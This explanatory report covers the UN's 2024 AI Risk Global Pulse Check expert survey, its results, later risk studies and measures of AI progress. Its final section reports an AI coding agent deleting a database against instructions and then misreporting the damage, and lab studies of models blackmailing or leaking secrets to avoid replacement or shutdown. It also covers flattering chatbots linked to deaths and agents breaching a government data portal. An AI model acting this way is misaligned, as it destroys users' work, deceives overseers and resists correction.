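# The AI Risk Global Pulse Check: the 2024 expert survey for the UN's advisory body on AI

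## Who ran the survey, and what exactly did it ask?

The AI Risk Global Pulse Check was a survey of experts about the harms of artificial intelligence (AI). A United Nations office ran it from 13 to 25 May 2024, and 348 people from 68 countries replied. They rated how concerned they were that harms from AI would grow over the next 18 months, to November 2025. Seven in ten were concerned or very concerned. Respondents also gave their expectations about the pace of AI, but they did not have to estimate any probabilities.

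The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published the results in September 2024 in its report *Governing AI for Humanity*. Annex E describes the method and includes most of the charts.

### The Advisory Body and OSET

The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body) was a temporary group that UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up in October 2023 to recommend how countries might govern AI together. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and from government, business, universities and civil society, and served in a personal capacity. The UN released their final report on 19 September 2024 with a press statement, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024).

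The Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology (OSET) ran the survey and also housed the Advisory Body's secretariat. Amandeep Singh Gill, the envoy who headed OSET, is also listed as a member of the Advisory Body. The Advisory Body asked for the survey, and its members then used the results in their own case for global governance. The Pulse Check was therefore close to an in-house exercise. OSET became the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies on 1 January 2025, as the United Nations announced in *A new UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* (2025).

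The advisory body's members chose to ask who is vulnerable, and to what, rather than draw up a complete list of AI risks, which they called "a fool's errand" because the technology changes so fast and is so widespread. A poll suited that approach because it could record what informed people worried about in one particular month without having to be complete.

The report's first recommendation was to create an international scientific panel on AI. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The United Nations (2026) released the panel's preliminary report on 1 July 2026.

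### From the invitation to the last question

OSET built its invitation list from its own contacts and those of the Advisory Body. The list included people who had joined the Advisory Body's "deep dives", expert discussions held that spring on subjects such as children, gender, the future of work, and peace and security. While the survey was open, OSET kept inviting more experts, especially from regions that have little say in debates about AI. It found them through regional networks and referrals from people who had already replied (snowball sampling). OSET asked everyone to answer for themselves, not their employer.

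One of the rating questions asked whether technical change in AI would speed up or slow down "in the next 18 months, compared to the last 3 months", and another asked the same about the adoption and application of AI. Respondents chose from five options, from "substantially decelerate" to "substantially accelerate". The comparison is strange because it sets 18 months against only three. An expert who thought the spring of 2024 was unusually busy had reason to give a lower rating than one who thought it was quiet, even if both expected the same pace of change over the next 18 months.

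Respondents then answered the survey's core question, rating their overall concern that existing or new harms from AI "will become substantially more serious and/or widespread in the next 18 months" from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned). The report's headline percentages combine the 4s and 5s. Respondents also said whether their concern had risen or fallen over the past three months.

OSET put the same core question about each of 14 harm areas, lettered a to n, which it offered as examples. The list mixes causes with consequences. It opens with four kinds of deliberate use: by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors (a), by states in armed conflict (b), by states against individuals, as in mass surveillance (c), and by companies against their customers (d). Two areas cover accidents, namely AI systems that take unintended actions on their own (e) and AI systems that interact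 in unintended ways, as when trading programs set off a crash (f). The remaining eight are kinds of damage:

- harms to labour (g)
- inequality that arises from control and ownership of AI (h)
- violations of intellectual property (i)
- damage to the integrity of information (j)
- wrong information in critical fields such as medicine (k)
- discrimination (l)
- human rights violations (m)
- environmental harm (n)

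These areas overlap a good deal. If a government spread faked videos to turn the public against a minority, the act would fit under c, j, l and m, so adding up the ratings could count the same harm more than once. For the letters, the report's charts are more reliable than its main text, which gives l for inequality and i for discrimination.

Respondents could explain their ratings in their own words, and several questions took only free-text answers. One was about emerging trends that might have the most surprising or significant effect on AI risks. Another was about which people, groups, economies or ecosystems respondents feared for most; 188 people gave usable answers, which OSET tagged with keywords. The charts are all labelled "n = 348" but leave out blank and "don't know" answers, so a given percentage may be based on somewhat fewer people.

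### Who answered

OSET sorted respondents by nationality into the UN's regional groups. The largest was the Western European and Others Group (WEOG), which here also includes the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Israel and Türkiye.

| Region | Respondents by nationality | Respondents by residence |
|---|---|---|
| WEOG | 175 | 198 |
| Africa | 67 | 58 |
| Asia-Pacific | 63 | 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 30 | 28 |
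| Eastern Europe | 13 | 10 |

The sample was split almost evenly by nationality, with 175 people from WEOG countries and 173 from elsewhere. More respondents lived in WEOG countries than outside them, because 38 nationals of other regions lived in WEOG countries and only 15 WEOG nationals lived elsewhere. The United States had 72 respondents, while China and Canada had 14 each.

Forty-three people held more than one nationality. OSET counted 34 of them under the country where they lived, because they were nationals of it. It counted the other nine under whichever of their nationalities had the fewest respondents. This second rule probably favours the smaller regions a little, but nine people are too few to change the totals much.

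Of the respondents, 127 reported technical expertise in training or developing AI. About three-quarters reported expertise in the politics, law or ethics of AI and technology. People could name several fields, but governance expertise was more common than technical expertise. Women made up 45% of the sample, and their share was nearly the same inside and outside WEOG, so differences between regions can't be explained simply by differences between men and women. Men were more likely than women to report technical expertise (43% compared with 28%).

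### What the sample can bear

Annex E doesn't say how many people were invited, so readers can't calculate a response rate. By comparison, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed AI researchers for the research group AI Impacts, reports that 15% of the 18,459 people invited at working email addresses replied. OSET gave an approximate number of invitations for the Opportunity Scan, a sister survey it ran for the Advisory Body a few months later, in August 2024, which asked only about the benefits of AI. It invited over 1,000 people and got 121 replies, a response rate of 12% at most.

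The sample size is a lesser worry. If OSET had drawn 348 of the world's AI experts at random, all had replied, and 71% were concerned, the usual margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.71 × 0.29 / 348), or about 5 percentage points either way. For the 13 Eastern Europeans alone, the same formula gives about 25 points.

But there is no such register, and OSET did not sample at random, so the 5 points measure only the error that chance would cause in a survey that did. They leave out the effect of who was invited and who replied, which can be large. If only 55% of the invited experts were concerned, but concerned people were twice as likely to answer, the survey would still have reported 71%. There is no evidence that this happened, but it can't be ruled out. Referrals could also have raised the figure, since people tend to recommend colleagues who think as they do.

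There is still a good case for this design, because surveys that recruit from the author lists of AI conferences inherit the make-up of those conferences. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2018, and 91% of respondents were men. Men also made up 89% of those who did not reply, so the imbalance was not a fault of their method. Even a perfect random sample of such authors would reveal little about what a lawyer in Nairobi or a civil servant in Bogotá fears from AI.

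The Advisory Body especially wanted views from neglected regions. It had counted 118 countries, most of them in the global South, that belonged to none of seven prominent international agreements and initiatives on AI. By seeking out respondents from these regions, OSET got responses from 67 Africans and from enough people outside WEOG to compare them with those inside it. However, any overall percentage depends on the mix of respondents OSET put together. The Pulse Check is good evidence of what a wide circle of experts around the UN worried about in May 2024 and a fair basis for ranking their worries, but it is a weak estimate of what AI experts in general believed.

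### Why concern is not a probability

A level of concern combines how likely a harm seems, how bad it would be, and how much the respondent cares about the people it would affect. So "71% were concerned" does not imply that experts thought the harm 71% likely, or even that they thought it likely. One expert might rate their concern about autonomous weapons a 5 because the consequences would be so grave, while putting the chance of a sharp worsening at one in ten. Another might be sure that copyright violations will multiply but rate their concern a 2.

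Grace and colleagues had the same problem when they asked 1,345 researchers how much concern 11 AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. They acknowledge that they cannot tell from the results which scenarios seemed especially disastrous and which seemed especially likely.

A later study suggests that experts' concern about a risk tracks the harm they expect from it to some extent, but not closely enough to stand in for it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 on 24 kinds of AI risk. Experts spread their probabilities over five levels of severity for risks in their own fields, and named their top three concerns from any field. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 8th by concern and 20th by expected severity, though part of the difference may come from who answered each question. Weapons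 and cyberattacks ranked near the top of both lists.

The word "substantially" is a second problem, because OSET set no threshold for it. Saeri and colleagues defined their levels, with "substantial" physical harm meaning 1 to 99 casualties and "catastrophic" meaning more than a million deaths. Pulse Check respondents had to set their own standards, so they might disagree about whether a 20% rise in deepfake fraud was substantial.

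These two gaps rule out any forecasting score. The Brier score, a common one, is the squared difference between a forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 80% to an event that happened scores 0.04, and one who gave it 30% scores 0.49. The Pulse Check has no probabilities to put into the formula and no agreed events to mark as 1 or 0.

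### A test that is still fair

We can still ask whether the harms grew. The wording was about change, so we have to compare the survey period, May 2024 to November 2025, with the time before it. A high level of fraud in 2025 doesn't show growth if fraud was just as high in 2023. Growth doesn't have to speed up to count, because a harm that was already rising could become "substantially more widespread" in 18 months just by continuing to rise.

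A period of equal length before the survey would begin in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and many uses of generative AI hardly existed. Almost anything measured from then shows enormous growth, so the level just before May 2024 is a better baseline where the data allow it.

Severity and spread should be judged on separate evidence, although the question joined them with "and/or". Ten thousand crude fake images show spread, but one deepfake that costs a company millions shows severity. A modest rise in reported incidents is weak evidence by itself, because counts can rise even if harm does not, such as when journalists take an interest, a new law requires companies to report, or a database hires staff. A series that one body has collected in the same way throughout is better evidence than a longer list of cases.

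Even a clear result would not measure how good the experts' judgment was, because people can reasonably worry about things that probably won't happen, and a warning may help to prevent the harm it describes. The comparison can show whether events moved in the direction the respondents feared, and whether the harm areas that worried them most were the ones that got worse.

### Was it the "most comprehensive" scan?

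The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* web page describes the Pulse Check as "the most comprehensive global horizon scanning exercise on AI risks to date". The press statement of September 2024 makes the same claim without limiting it to risks, but neither source gives a measure of comprehensiveness.

The claim is wrong on size, because Grace and colleagues had published a survey with 2,778 respondents, eight times as many as the Pulse Check, in January 2024, eight months before the UN's report. They put their questions about worrying scenarios to only part of the sample, but even those questions had almost four times as many respondents as the whole UN survey. They also asked about things OSET did not, including when AI might manage 39 specific tasks and the probability of human extinction. To guard against bias, they registered their analysis plan in advance, kept the invitation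 vague so that it would not attract people with strong views, and randomly varied the wording of questions to see how much it mattered.

The Pulse Check had a broader mix of respondents than the AI Impacts survey, whose respondents had all published at one of six AI venues. Grace and colleagues themselves warn that such researchers may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that shape how AI develops. OSET also asked about slightly more kinds of harm, 14 against 11, and about a period short enough that the answers can be checked. The UN could perhaps have defended the narrower claim that no earlier survey had asked experts from so many disciplines and regions about so many near-term harms.

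The UN does not seem to have repeated the Pulse Check. The United Nations (2024) designed its larger Global Risks Perception Survey as a separate project covering global risks of every kind, and more than 1,100 people in 136 countries took part, according to the IISD, a sustainable-development institute. The raw answers to the Pulse Check do not seem to be public. The UN's page for the report links to the text in six languages and mentions no dataset, whereas Saeri and colleagues put all their data online. Without the individual answers, outside researchers cannot reweight the regions or check whether the people who expected AI to speed up were also the most worried.

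## What did the experts answer?

On the survey's core question, about the growth of AI harms by November 2025, 40% of respondents were very concerned and 31% were concerned. Another 18% were somewhat concerned, 9% slightly and 2% not at all. The mean rating was 3.98 out of 5.

Half the respondents said their concern had risen over the previous three months, 48% said it had not changed, and almost none said it had fallen. Women and people from outside WEOG reported a rise more often than others. These answers rely on respondents' memory, because OSET had not surveyed the same people in February.

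### Which harms worried them most

The table lists the harm areas from highest to lowest mean rating. The last two columns show differences between groups. For example, +0.41 means women's mean rating was 0.41 points above men's on the five-point scale. The letters match those in the charts of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI.

| Harm area | Very concerned (%) | Concerned (%) | Total (%) | Women minus men | Non-WEOG minus WEOG |
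|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| j. Damage to information integrity | 51 | 27 | 78 | +0.41 | −0.15 |
| b. State use in armed conflict | 46 | 29 | 75 | +0.15 | +0.17 |
| h. Inequalities from control of AI | 48 | 26 | 74 | +0.33 | +0.08 |
| a. Malicious use by non-State actors | 42 | 30 | 72 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| l. Discrimination | 38 | 29 | 67 | +0.60 | +0.20 |
| c. State use that harms individuals | 33 | 32 | 65 | +0.29 | +0.05 |
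| m. Human rights violations | 37 | 24 | 61 | +0.63 | +0.16 |
| k. Inaccurate information in critical fields | 32 | 26 | 58 | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| d. Corporate use that harms customers | 29 | 32 | 61 | +0.44 | +0.29 |
| i. Intellectual property violations | 27 | 27 | 54 | +0.29 | +0.13 |
| n. Environmental harm | 26 | 29 | 55 | +0.54 | +0.06 |
| g. Harms to labour | 22 | 30 | 52 | +0.16 | +0.18 |
| e. Unintended autonomous actions | 16 | 26 | 42 | +0.25 | +0.34 |
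| f. Unintended multi-agent interactions | 11 | 27 | 38 | +0.29 | −0.06 |

Information integrity, which covers disinformation and impersonation, was the only area where more than half of respondents were very concerned. The next three areas were close together. Slightly more respondents were very concerned about inequality than about armed conflict, although armed conflict had the higher total.

Respondents worried least about AI systems going wrong on their own, and much more about what people, companies and governments would do with AI. Even so, 42% were concerned or very concerned about unintended autonomous actions, which OSET illustrated with loss of human control and deceptive behaviour by AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal with little human oversight).

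The average of the 14 area means is about 3.7, below the 3.98 for overall concern. Respondents seem to have answered the overall question with their worst fears in mind. The 71% therefore doesn't mean that seven in ten were worried about every area, and only narrow majorities were worried about three of them (i, n and g).

Alongside the low ratings for accidents, the Advisory Body reported that one in six of those very concerned about unintended harms named agentic systems among the emerging trends to watch. That is 16 people at most, because even if nobody gave a 5 to both e and f, only about 94 people were very concerned about one or the other. The Advisory Body gave no figure for the other respondents, so readers can't tell whether this group named agents more often than the others did.

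### What they expected of the pace

More respondents expected AI adoption to speed up than expected technical change to do so. Compared with the previous three months, 89% expected adoption and application to accelerate over the next 18 months, including 34% who expected a substantial acceleration. Almost nobody expected adoption to slow down. For technical change, such as the release of new models, 74% expected acceleration (30% substantial), 21% expected the same pace and 5% expected a slower one.

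People with experience of training or developing AI were slightly less likely than other respondents to expect faster technical change (71% against 76%) and slightly more likely to expect faster adoption (94% against 87%). With groups of 127 and 221, the first gap could easily be due to chance, and the second is only slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

The Advisory Body used these expectations to argue that AI was moving too fast for traditional regulation. The answers are consistent with that argument but don't prove it, since an expert could expect hospitals and ministries to adopt AI faster and welcome the change. The expectations also help explain why most of the harms ranked near the top, such as faked videos, biased hiring tools and surveillance, could spread through wider use of models that already existed in May 2024, without a technical breakthrough within 18 months.

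### Women, regions and technical expertise

The usual 95% margin on a difference between two groups' means is only a rough guide to which gaps chance might explain, because OSET did not sample at random. Ratings on the core question had a standard deviation of about 1.06 points, so the margin for the survey's 155 women and 191 men is 1.96 × 1.06 × √(1/155 + 1/191), or about 0.22 points. It rises to as much as 0.27 for some single areas, where opinions varied more. WEOG and non-WEOG respondents divide almost evenly, so the same margin applies to them.

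Women were more concerned than men in all 14 areas, and in ten of them the gap exceeded 0.27. The gap was largest on human rights violations (0.63), discrimination (0.60) and the environment (0.54). It was small on armed conflict and labour, and almost zero on malicious use by non-State actors (0.05). If women had simply tended to pick higher numbers, the gap would be similar everywhere, so at least part of it reflects different views of particular harms. People who worry about one kind of harm also tend to worry about the others, which makes it less striking that the gap ran in the same direction in all 14 areas.

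Technical expertise does not explain the difference between women's and men's answers. On the core question, women who had trained or developed AI averaged 4.07, and men with that experience averaged 3.89. Among everyone else, women averaged 4.17 and men 3.82. The gap was wider inside the Western European and Others Group (WEOG) than outside it.

The regional differences were weaker. Non-WEOG respondents were more concerned in 12 areas, but only three of those gaps are too large to be easily explained by chance: inaccurate information in critical fields (0.35 points), unintended autonomous actions (0.34) and corporate use that harms customers (0.29). WEOG respondents were more concerned about information integrity, by 0.15 points, and multi-agent interactions, by 0.06, but these gaps are too small to support a conclusion.

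Grouping everyone outside WEOG together also hides differences between regions. Mean overall concern was highest among African respondents (4.26) and lowest among those from Asia-Pacific (3.79), with WEOG at 3.93. The gap of 0.47 between the African group (67 members) and the Asia-Pacific group (63) exceeds the margin for groups of that size, about 0.37. Asia-Pacific respondents were below the survey average on human rights, State surveillance and the environment, but above it on autonomous actions and inaccurate information.

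Respondents from Africa and from Latin America and the Caribbean worried most about State use of AI in armed conflict, with means of 4.45 and 4.43. Information integrity came first overall largely because WEOG respondents, who made up half the sample, rated it highest. Latin American and Caribbean respondents also stood out on labour, which they rated half a point above the survey average, but there were only 30 of them, so that result is suggestive at best. OSET advised caution in interpreting results for the 13 Eastern Europeans, whose mean of 4.00 could easily be off by half a point.

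Technical expertise made little difference. Respondents who had trained or developed AI averaged 3.95 on the core question, and the others averaged 4.00. This gap is partly due to the larger share of men in the technical group. Among men, those with technical experience were slightly more concerned than those without it. Technical and non-technical respondents also gave nearly the same ratings to autonomous actions and multi-agent interactions, so the presence of lawyers and policy specialists does not explain why accidents ranked low. Age also made little difference, with group means between 3.89 and 4.07.

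### Who they thought was most at risk

Of the 188 people who gave usable answers about whom AI might harm, 46 named the global South and 43 named marginalized communities. Children, women, young people, creative workers and people whose jobs could be automated also came up often. Less common answers included journalists, coders, people early in their careers, and people who treat AI as a companion.

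The most common answer came from about a quarter of those who replied, or 13% of the whole sample. The categories also overlap, because OSET counted "global South", "Africans" and "sub-Saharan Africans" as separate keywords. A girl in rural Malawi could belong to half a dozen categories.

The Advisory Body concluded from these varied answers and the differences between groups that any effort to define shared risks needs inclusive representation. Otherwise, it argued, policy could miss the concerns of some of the people AI will affect. It linked this to its first two recommendations, an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue between governments.

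The survey supports this conclusion less firmly than the Advisory Body implied. WEOG and non-WEOG respondents put the same four areas at the top and the same two at the bottom, so a survey of WEOG experts alone would have produced much the same list of priorities. It would have understated concern about wrong medical advice or AI acting on its own, a modest loss. Readers can't use the free-text answers to resolve the question, because OSET did not publish them by region. The ratings suggest that leaving out women would have distorted the results more than leaving out the global South.

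There are two good replies to this. First, experts whom a UN office can reach through its own contacts may be more alike than their compatriots are, which would make regional differences look smaller than they are. Second, people may have a right to take part in decisions that affect them even if their answers match everybody else's, though this argument is about fairness and doesn't depend on survey results.

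### How a later panel ranked the risks

The 2026 study by Saeri and colleagues covered a similar set of harms late in the survey period. The researchers were from the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions several times and sees its own results between rounds. In September 2025, the 272 experts from 37 countries gave ratings and reasons. In October and November, the researchers showed them how the panel had answered, with the reasons but without names, and let them revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

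For each risk, the experts estimated the probability that the harm it caused by late 2030 would fall at each of five levels of severity, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). The researchers reduced these probabilities to a weighted average. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of an expert who assigns 20% to negligible harm, 30% to minor, 30% to substantial, 15% to severe and 5% to catastrophic. Multiplying each percentage by its level's number and adding the results (0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.25) gives an expected severity of 2.55. The Pulse Check's ratings also run from 1 to 5, but expected severity summarizes a forecast, so a 3.49 on this scale does not indicate less worry than the Pulse Check's 3.98.

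The experts gave probabilities for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organizations add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Five risks had the highest expected severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Expected severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5 |
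| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8 |

The five are so close that their order means very little. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. This finding drew attention, and MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* puts it first. More than a million deaths, a loss of over $100 billion, or damage on a comparable scale to democracy or privacy counted as a catastrophe. The risks overlap, and the researchers warned in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) against combining the 24 probabilities into one figure.

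The probabilities may be too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030, but those were for much worse catastrophes, such as 800 million deaths. The ranking of the risks is probably more reliable than the percentages, since a general tendency to overestimate would raise all the percentages together.

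The question about experts' top three concerns offers the best comparison with the Pulse Check. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralization (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Loss of consensus reality, where people no longer agree on basic facts, tied with dangerous capabilities at 21.6%. These shares look low beside the Pulse Check's 78% only because each expert could choose just three risks. If they had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%.

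Most of this list matches the Pulse Check's top four areas. Weapons and cyberattacks correspond to armed conflict and malicious use, power centralization to inequality from the control of AI, and the two information risks to information integrity. The two panels had largely the same main worries, though they were recruited in different ways, about a year and a half apart.

The exception is dangerous capabilities, a term that covers AI systems with abilities such as deception, weapons design, hacking or copying themselves. The closest harm area in the Pulse Check is unintended autonomous actions, which ranked 13th of 14. That low ranking doesn't necessarily mean that experts had changed their minds about AI acting on its own.

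The wording of the questions alone could explain this difference. Dangerous capabilities include those that criminals or governments might misuse, so an expert could choose them while thinking only of terrorists with a bioweapon. OSET's wording ruled out deliberate use. A closer match in the Delphi study, AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, was not in the top five by severity or by concern.

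The time horizon matters even more. According to MIT Sloan, the Delphi researchers chose five years because it was short enough for grounded judgments and long enough to include emerging risks. An expert who thought AI agents would become dangerous in 2028 had good reason to rate them low in May 2024 and high in the Delphi study, without changing their mind. The severity scale also gives more weight to rare disasters, whereas Pulse Check respondents could weigh a likely but limited harm as heavily as they liked.

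Differences between the panels are harder to judge. The Delphi experts were 68% men, and 79% of those who gave a region were from Europe or North America. Only two were from Africa and three from Latin America and the Caribbean. In the Pulse Check, women and non-WEOG respondents were more concerned about autonomous actions, so a panel with fewer of them should have been less worried. Gender and region therefore can't explain why dangerous capabilities ranked so high. Professional focus might, because the Delphi study required experience or published work on AI risk or governance, and the Pulse Check did not.

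Some real change of opinion is still plausible, but only the same question put to comparable people on both dates could measure it.

The same caution applies to the environment and jobs, which ranked 11th and 12th in the Pulse Check. In the Delphi study, environmental harm and "inequality and unemployment" were among only five risks whose chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% with pragmatic mitigations. Slow damage can total $100 billion over five years and still seem modest over 18 months. Also, experts rated severity only in fields they knew, so the figure for environmental harm came from at most 34 people, the smallest group for any risk. They may have specialized in the subject because it worried them.

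## Did AI speed up, and did autonomous systems cause the harm that few experts feared?

Technical change in AI sped up after May 2024, as 74% of respondents expected, and many more people and companies adopted AI, as 89% expected. But neither question can be answered clearly, because OSET asked for a comparison with only the previous three months. Autonomous AI systems did little known harm before the survey period ended in November 2025, and the more serious cases came in 2026.

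### Two measures of technical change

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, explain the method. METR timed skilled professionals on tasks that took them anywhere from a second to many hours. It then gave the same tasks to AI agents, about eight times each, and fitted a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs:

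chance of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and zero into one half. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero, so *h* is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR calls *h* the agent's 50% time horizon.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can work alone, and agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. The tasks are also tidier than most real work. Horizons are four to six times shorter when agents must succeed 80% of the time.

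The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines about 40 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. Its scale is arbitrary, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The table gives Epoch AI's index scores and the time horizons from METR (2026), a January revision that uses more tasks.

| Model | Release | Time horizon (minutes) | Index score |
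|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 | 128.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 150.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 150.0 |

GPT-4o came out on 13 May 2024, the day the survey opened, and Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, so the two models span the survey period almost exactly. In those 560 days the horizon grew 64-fold, doubling about every 93 days. It had not doubled in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. These figures are rough because the error range for Claude Opus 4.5 alone runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

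Trends fitted to many models also steepened. Epoch AI found that the best index score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. METR's measure doubled every 6.6 months until October 2024 and every 4.6 months since, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). METR's own fit shows faster growth, with a doubling every 89 days for models released since the start of 2024, though its older set of tasks gave 109 days.

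The choice of tasks clearly matters, and METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks, relying on estimates for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much uncertainty about the human times affects the results. A systematic error in those times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, so the trend is more reliable than any single model's horizon in the table.

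The speed-up may not extend to all of AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, apparently because of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train their models on the results. Progress stayed steady on the fourth, which allows a model only five attempts at a problem and no outside tools.

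### The trouble with a three-month baseline

"The last 3 months" ran from mid-February to mid-May 2024. METR's measure is too imprecise for so short a period. The time horizon it tracks grows by about 37% in three months at its long-run rate, while the error range for GPT-4o is 3 to 10 minutes.

The index does a little better. The record rose from GPT-4's 126.2 in mid-February 2024 to 127.6 by 12 May, a pace of about 6 points a year. GPT-4o, released the next day as the survey opened, raised it to 128.8, which brings the pace to about 10. From then until Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1 in November 2025, the record rose by about 16 points a year, faster than either baseline. But both baselines rest on a three-month gain of 2.6 points at most, which is smaller than the uncertainty in each score.

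Counting releases, which OSET gives as an example of technical change, suggests a slowdown instead. Three models set a record on the index in the baseline months, if GPT-4o is included. Nine did so in the following 18 months, so the rate fell from one a month to one every two months. But the later records were bigger improvements, averaging 2.7 points compared with 0.9 for the earlier ones.

Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, which falls within the baseline period, so AI progress may already have been fast that spring.

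Neither measure can settle the question as OSET worded it. But most respondents probably interpreted it more simply, as whether AI would improve faster than it had recently. By that interpretation, the 74% were right, at least for programming and mathematics.

### More users, or faster growth?

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and over 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu (*ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*, October 2025). These two figures aren't enough to tell whether growth sped up.

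In the 23 months from November 2023, ChatGPT grew from 100 million to 800 million users, doubling about once every eight months. At a perfectly steady growth rate, it would have gained 100 million users in the first eight months and 400 million in the last eight. The figures OpenAI announced along the way, 200 million in August 2024 and 400 million in February 2025, are close to this steady path. Experts could therefore see either a sharp acceleration or hardly any, depending on whether they looked at new users per month or percentage growth.

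Official figures on business use are ambiguous in the same way. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 8% of enterprises used AI in 2023 and 13.5% in early 2024, according to the think tank Centre for Future Generations. Eurostat's figure for 2025 was 20%. The yearly gain rose from 5.5 percentage points to 6.5, but proportional growth slowed from 69% to 48%. Estimates also differ widely between surveys. The consultancy Strand Partners put EU business adoption in 2023 at 33%, four times Eurostat's figure, so change over time is better measured within one series than by mixing them.

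OSET's example was new uses of AI in business and government, which neither series fully measures. A company that moves from one chatbot to 50 automated processes still counts as one enterprise using AI. The Scientific Panel concluded that adoption had "accelerated broadly, and unevenly", with the global South far behind. The 89% were right that use would spread quickly. They were also right about acceleration if it means more new users each month, but there is less evidence for it if it means a rising growth rate.

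### Accidents during the survey period

Respondents worried least about two harm areas, unintended autonomous actions (e) and unintended interactions among AI systems (f). In May 2024 few people used AI agents for anything important, so almost any accident would have been an increase, and it is more useful to ask how bad the accidents were.

One of the best-known cases from the survey period happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. He had told it to make no further changes, but it deleted his project's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly reported that he couldn't restore it. Lemkin got the data back, and Replit's chief executive apologized, as *Fortune* reported that month. The case fits area e exactly because the deletion was unintended and against instructions, and the agent's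 account of the damage was false, but the harm was small and reversible.

Laboratory findings from the same period were more alarming. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a study for the AI company Anthropic, placed 16 models in fictional companies where they could read and send email. When they faced replacement, or their goals conflicted with the company's, models from every developer in the study sometimes tried to blackmail an executive or leaked secrets. The researchers had designed the scenarios to leave few other options, and they knew of no such behaviour in real use. The Scientific Panel also reports that AI systems have broken safety instructions in laboratories to avoid being shut down. These results are evidence of what could go wrong, but they can't count as the growth in harm that OSET asked about, because nobody outside the laboratory suffered any harm.

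Chatbots that flatter and agree with vulnerable users are harder to classify. The Scientific Panel links this behaviour to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths, and OSET's examples for area e did include "manipulative agentic actions". But these chatbots were holding conversations, as their makers had built them to do, rather than pursuing a goal of their own with little oversight. The deaths therefore fit better under corporate use that harms customers (d). If they are counted under e instead, respondents badly underrated that area.

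There is even less to report for area f. OSET's examples were economic flash crashes and trading programs that collude. No market crash that investigators traced to interacting AI systems became known during the survey period, and such a crash would have been hard to miss. Trading programs, however, could collude to keep prices high for years without anyone noticing. In July 2026, the Scientific Panel still called the risks of interaction among agents "poorly understood".

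There were surely more accidents than the public heard about. A company whose agent destroys a customer's files has little reason to announce it, and even in mid-2026 the EU's requirement to report serious incidents with high-risk AI systems had not yet taken effect. Minor accidents could have been common, but a disaster would have been much harder to hide.

### What happened after November 2025

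By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (*Fortune*, October 2026). In June, one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (*Information Age*, November 2026).

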